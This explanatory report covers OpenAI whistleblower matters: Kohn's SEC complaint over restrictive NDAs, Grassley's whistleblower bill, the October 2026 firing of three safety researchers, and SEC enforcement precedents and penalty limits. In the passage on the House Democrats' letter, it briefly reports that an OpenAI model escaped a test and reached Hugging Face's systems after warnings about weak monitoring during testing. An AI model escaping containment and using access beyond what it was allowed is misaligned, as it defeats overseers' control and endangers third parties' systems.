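Grassley is the most direct link between the complaint and the bill. He read the July 1 letter, questioned OpenAI about it, and introduced the bill nine months later. His office cited his letter to OpenAI when it promoted the bill. The complaint probably helped draw his attention to AI companies, but he had already campaigned against restrictive NDAs for more than a decade and might have introduced the bill anyway.

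### Where the bill stands

The Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions has jurisdiction over the bill. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in 2025 to support the bill. Bullock and Arnold thought it was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, because it had support from both parties and the industry had offered no substantial opposition.

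Congress still had not passed the whistleblower bill more than a year after its introduction. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense policy bill. Congress treats the defense bill as must-pass, so an amendment to it can become law without a separate vote on the original proposal. In July, Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill to protest the Trump administration's handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. In August, Sayidali and colleagues still saw the amendment as the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They also noted that a broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, contained its own whistleblower protections.

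### The dismissals of October 2026

In a separate matter, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. The dispute was over their contacts with an outside AI safety group, not a report to the SEC, and it arose more than two years after Kohn filed the complaint.

OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Constantin (2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*) adds that the three deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

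On October 8 the fired researchers published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership. Huo reported that they said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety. They also warned that the firings might have a "chilling" effect on other employees, according to *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

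The two accounts are partly compatible. A company's rules on sensitive information can cover how employees communicate as well as what they reveal, so the researchers might have broken a rule without disclosing a secret. They could also have broken a rule but lost their jobs mainly for being outspoken. If the messages are gone, neither side can easily prove what was in them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded more broadly that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

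The AI Whistleblower Protection Act might not have helped the three even if Congress had passed it. It covers reports to the government and within the company, so their conversations with a researcher at a private organization would fall outside it. They would have a stronger claim if they could show that OpenAI fired them for raising concerns internally.

On October 29, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

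Sayidali and colleagues had written in August that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

The House Democrats linked the firings to a security breach earlier in 2026, in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months beforehand that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives had answered that the tests needed to move fast so the models could ship on time. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI did not mention those warnings in its August 31 reply to an earlier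 letter from Casar.

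## What is publicly known about SEC action

No public record shows whether the SEC investigated OpenAI's contracts. Kohn told The Washington Post in July 2024 that the agency had responded to the complaint, but he is the only source for this. The newspaper could not determine whether the SEC had opened an investigation, and the agency did not answer its request for comment.

The Post did not report what the response was, and it could have been anything from a routine receipt to a call from an investigator. Kohn's firm, Kohn, Kohn and Colapinto, referred to "the integrity of the investigation" in its *Press Release SEC AI Whistleblower Complaint* (2024), but that phrase does not establish that an investigation had begun, because the July 1 letter had only just asked the commissioners to approve one.

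The SEC has probably not issued an order against OpenAI over its agreements. An order against such a prominent company would almost certainly have been widely reported, and searches of a general web index and a news index on December 6, 2026 found none. The searches also found no report that the agency had closed an inquiry into the agreements, and no disclosure of such an inquiry by OpenAI. The web index runs months behind, and the searches did not cover the SEC's own lists of releases or EDGAR, its database of company filings.

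The SEC could investigate OpenAI without the public knowing, because it normally keeps its inquiries confidential unless it brings a case, and it often closes them without accusing anyone. A private company usually has no duty to disclose that an investigation has begun or ended. SEC staff generally do not tell whistleblowers how a case is going, so even Kohn may not know. Senator Grassley asked OpenAI about SEC investigations since 2023, but OpenAI has not published an answer.

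### Would a stock market listing reveal more?

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement with the SEC describing its business, finances and legal risks. OpenAI's could be the first document that requires it to publicly disclose a dispute with the agency. But Sam Altman ruled out going public in 2026, as *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported in September.

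State attorneys general have asked the SEC to scrutinize OpenAI's "initial registration documents", according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering*. They wanted investors to learn about conflicts of interest and executives' transactions, issues separate from Kohn's allegations. It is possible that any registration documents are not yet public, because companies may first submit a draft to the SEC confidentially.

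Even a public filing might not settle the question, because companies only have to disclose legal proceedings that are material, meaning they would matter to investors. A possible fine of a few hundred thousand dollars would be trivial for OpenAI, so its lawyers could reasonably decide to leave it out.

### The earlier inquiry into OpenAI's investors

The SEC did investigate OpenAI over a different matter. In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that the agency was examining whether the company had misled its investors. The inquiry began after the board fired Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". He returned less than two weeks later.

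The SEC subpoenaed OpenAI in December 2023, six months before Kohn filed the complaint, so the complaint cannot have prompted this inquiry. Officials in New York sought internal records from current and former directors and staff, and asked some senior people to preserve documents. According to Bloomberg's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024), the agency was studying Altman's internal communications.

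Some of the Journal's sources considered the inquiry a predictable reaction to the board's statement. One said the SEC had not identified any specific statement by Altman as misleading, according to the article reposted by OODA Loop. An SEC spokesperson would not comment on whether an investigation existed, according to PYMNTS's *SEC Investigates Whether Sam Altman's Politicking Misled OpenAI Investors*. The search found no report that the inquiry has closed.

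The inquiry shows that the SEC was willing to investigate OpenAI while it was still private. Vague references to "the SEC investigation of OpenAI" may mean this inquiry, so they are not reliable evidence about the NDAs. SEC staff could have examined the contracts within the already open inquiry, but nothing public indicates that they did.

### How the allegations compare with earlier cases

The SEC has enforced Rule 21F-17(a) mostly through settled orders, in which a company accepts a penalty without a trial. It announced the first, against KBR, in *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015). The following year it fined BlueLinx, an Atlanta distributor of building products, over severance agreements, according to the SEC's *Company Paying Penalty for Violating Key Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2016). The largest penalty in the table is J.P. Morgan's $18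 million, announced in the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024). The most recent is from the SEC's order against the shoe retailer Foot Locker, *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026).

| Company | Restrictive term | Penalty | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR, April 2015 | Witnesses in internal investigations needed the legal department's approval to discuss them | $130,000 | Amended the form and agreed to contact US employees who had signed it |
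| BlueLinx, August 2016 | Departing employees gave up whistleblower awards or risked losing severance pay | $265,000 | Agreed to amend its agreements, contact former employees and certify that it had done so |
| Monolith, September 2023 | Certain departing employees gave up whistleblower awards | $225,000 | Notified former employees before the settlement |
| J.P. Morgan Securities, January 2024 | Clients who received more than $1,000 from the firm signed confidential releases | $18 million | Took remedial steps before the settlement |
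| Foot Locker, May 2026 | Departing employees gave up whistleblower awards | $148,000 | Had already removed the term; no duty to notify former employees |

On one day in September 2024, the SEC also announced settlements with seven public companies over agreements that made employees give up whistleblower awards. Together the companies paid more than $3 million. OpenAI was not among them, but the SEC had received Kohn's complaint only about three months earlier, which is a short time to investigate and settle a case.

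In the July 1 letter, Kohn matched each of his four allegations to earlier orders. He cited a 2022 order against the security company Brink's on non-disparagement, and several cases, including KBR, on prior consent. His objection to secret agreements cited the J.P. Morgan case, in which clients had to keep the existence and terms of their settlements confidential. He cited BlueLinx and four other companies on award waivers.

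The award cases are the most numerous and the most alike, so an order against OpenAI over awards would require the least new reasoning from the SEC. The J.P. Morgan case involved a brokerage firm's clients, so it is less comparable to an employment contract. It is more relevant to Kohn's request that the SEC inspect OpenAI's investor agreements, because the SEC applied the rule to people who never worked for the company.

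Monolith remains the best answer to the objection that OpenAI is private. Foot Locker adds a little support because, by the time of the order, it was a wholly owned subsidiary of Dick's Sporting Goods and had ended its SEC registration. But its shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange when employees signed the agreements, so the case does not test whether the rule applies to a company that has always been private.

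### A waiver that allowed reporting

Foot Locker's separation agreements expressly allowed employees to file charges with the SEC and take part in its investigations, but required them to give up "any award of monetary or other benefits" that resulted. The SEC found a violation even though it knew of no one who had stayed silent because of the clause and of no attempt by Foot Locker to enforce it.

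OpenAI's best defense is that its general release let departing staff give information to any agency. The Foot Locker order weakens that defense, because permission to report does little to justify a clause that takes away the reward for reporting.

OpenAI could still point to a difference in wording. Foot Locker's waiver covered any award resulting from a charge or proceeding "by you, anyone else on your behalf, or otherwise". The waiver in OpenAI's release is narrower and arguably does not cover SEC awards. Kohn may have given the SEC other contracts with a clearer waiver.

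### Does correcting a contract end the matter?

Kohn relied on the SEC's case against KBR to argue that enforcement was still needed despite OpenAI's reforms. When the SEC announced the case, Sean McKessy, then head of its whistleblower office, told other employers to review and amend "existing and historical agreements". His advice supports Kohn's view that a company has to deal with old contracts as well as new ones.

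The KBR case is a weaker precedent for a company that corrects its contracts before the SEC contacts it. The SEC described KBR's amendment as voluntary but did not say whether KBR made it before or after investigators contacted the company. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms in May 2024, before Kohn went to the SEC.

Foot Locker's case is closer to OpenAI's situation. The company began removing the award waiver in March 2024, before SEC staff contacted it about the issue, but it missed some templates, and employees kept signing the waiver until June. The SEC charged it anyway, so the case supports Kohn's legal point better than the one he cited, although the SEC might have had a reason to let the matter go if the correction had been complete.

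Neither case shows that the SEC must act, or even that it usually does. Companies that fixed their contracts and persuaded the agency not to act do not appear in any list of orders, so nobody outside the SEC can tell how many there are.

The KBR and BlueLinx settlements support Kohn's request that OpenAI notify past employees. The Foot Locker order does not, because it requires the company to pay and to obey the rule in future, but not to tell the 148 people who signed that they can still accept an award.

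### Enforcement under Paul Atkins

Kohn addressed his letter to Gary Gensler, who left the SEC in January 2025. Paul Atkins became chairman that April. The SEC's settlement with Foot Locker was the first of its kind since January 2025 and the first under Atkins, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026).

The SEC now brings fewer cases and gives priority to clear fraud and measurable harm to investors. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) reports that David Woodcock, who took over as enforcement director in May 2026, has endorsed "quality over quantity" and promised to reward companies that cooperate. Given those priorities, the SEC seems unlikely to bring a case over a restrictive contract that nobody enforced.

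The SEC nevertheless charged Foot Locker without alleging fraud or harm to investors, and despite the company's cooperation, as the law firm Pillsbury pointed out. Another firm, Freshfields, argued that the SEC "over-enforces" the rules that protect its whistleblower program while it narrows its other work. A single order in more than a year is limited evidence for that conclusion, and law firms have a commercial reason to tell companies that their contracts still need checking.

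Foot Locker's penalty came to $1,000 for each of the 148 agreements. Morrison Foerster considered this a significant decrease from many earlier fines for similar violations. Kohn had asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement, and the Foot Locker case suggests that even a penalty calculated this way could be small. But according to the order, the SEC took Foot Locker's prompt corrections and cooperation into account, and it could demand more from a company that used broader restrictions or resisted an investigation.

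The SEC has also changed its settlement terms. In May 2026 it dropped a policy, more than 50 years old, that barred companies from denying its allegations after a settlement. KBR and BlueLinx had settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Foot Locker settled after the change, so its settlement says only "without admitting" them. If OpenAI settled now, it could pay a fine and still publicly deny wrongdoing.

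For OpenAI, the Foot Locker order mainly shows that the SEC still enforces the rule and that an early correction does not guarantee that a company will avoid enforcement. The order is not evidence that the SEC is investigating OpenAI. It also does not show how the present commission would treat the consent and secrecy clauses, because it concerned only awards.

### The five-year limit on penalties

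It may already be too late for the SEC to fine OpenAI over some of its contracts. Under a general federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 2462, the government has five years to begin a case for a civil penalty. That period normally starts when the violation occurs, not when the SEC learns of it.

If the violation occurred when an employee signed a release, the SEC ordinarily has five years from that date to seek a penalty. By early December 2026, that limit had passed for releases signed before early December 2021. Jason Kwon told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019, so the limit has probably passed for some of the earliest releases. For a release signed in April 2024, shortly before OpenAI changed its exit papers, the SEC has until April 2029.

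There are several ways around the limit:

- The SEC and a company can agree to stop the clock while an investigation continues. If OpenAI has signed such an agreement, the public would not necessarily know.
- A company that wants to settle can choose not to raise the limit as a defense.
- Rule 21F-17(a) also forbids threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement, so a new threat based on an old contract could be a new violation with its own five years.
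- The SEC might argue that an uncorrected clause keeps impeding people for as long as it remains in force, although a court might reject that argument.

The Foot Locker order shows that the time limit can be flexible in a settlement. It covers agreements signed as early as July 2020, almost six years before the order, and the penalty matches a count of agreements that includes those older ones. The order does not explain why the SEC could still act on them.

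The five-year limit applies to penalties. Since 2021 the SEC has generally had ten years to seek other remedies, such as an injunction, so it could still try to stop OpenAI from relying on an old clause after it is too late to fine the company for it.

### What a small fine would mean for the whistleblower

A penalty the size of Foot Locker's would be far below the $1 million threshold for a whistleblower award. Even the combined fines against KBR, BlueLinx, Monolith and Foot Locker total only $768,000. At $1,000 per agreement, the SEC would have to penalize OpenAI for more than 1,000 agreements for the client to qualify.

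Without the threshold, an award of 10 to 30 percent of Foot Locker's $148,000 would be between $14,800 and $44,400. That is little compensation for someone who has risked a career in a small industry. Freshfields notes that the SEC has also been denying more award claims.

The client would have a better chance of an award if investigators looking into the contracts found larger misconduct. Kohn asked the SEC to look into any misconduct that the NDAs had kept employees from disclosing, and the agency can combine sanctions from cases that arise from the same core facts. A modest fine over the contracts could then count toward the $1 million threshold.
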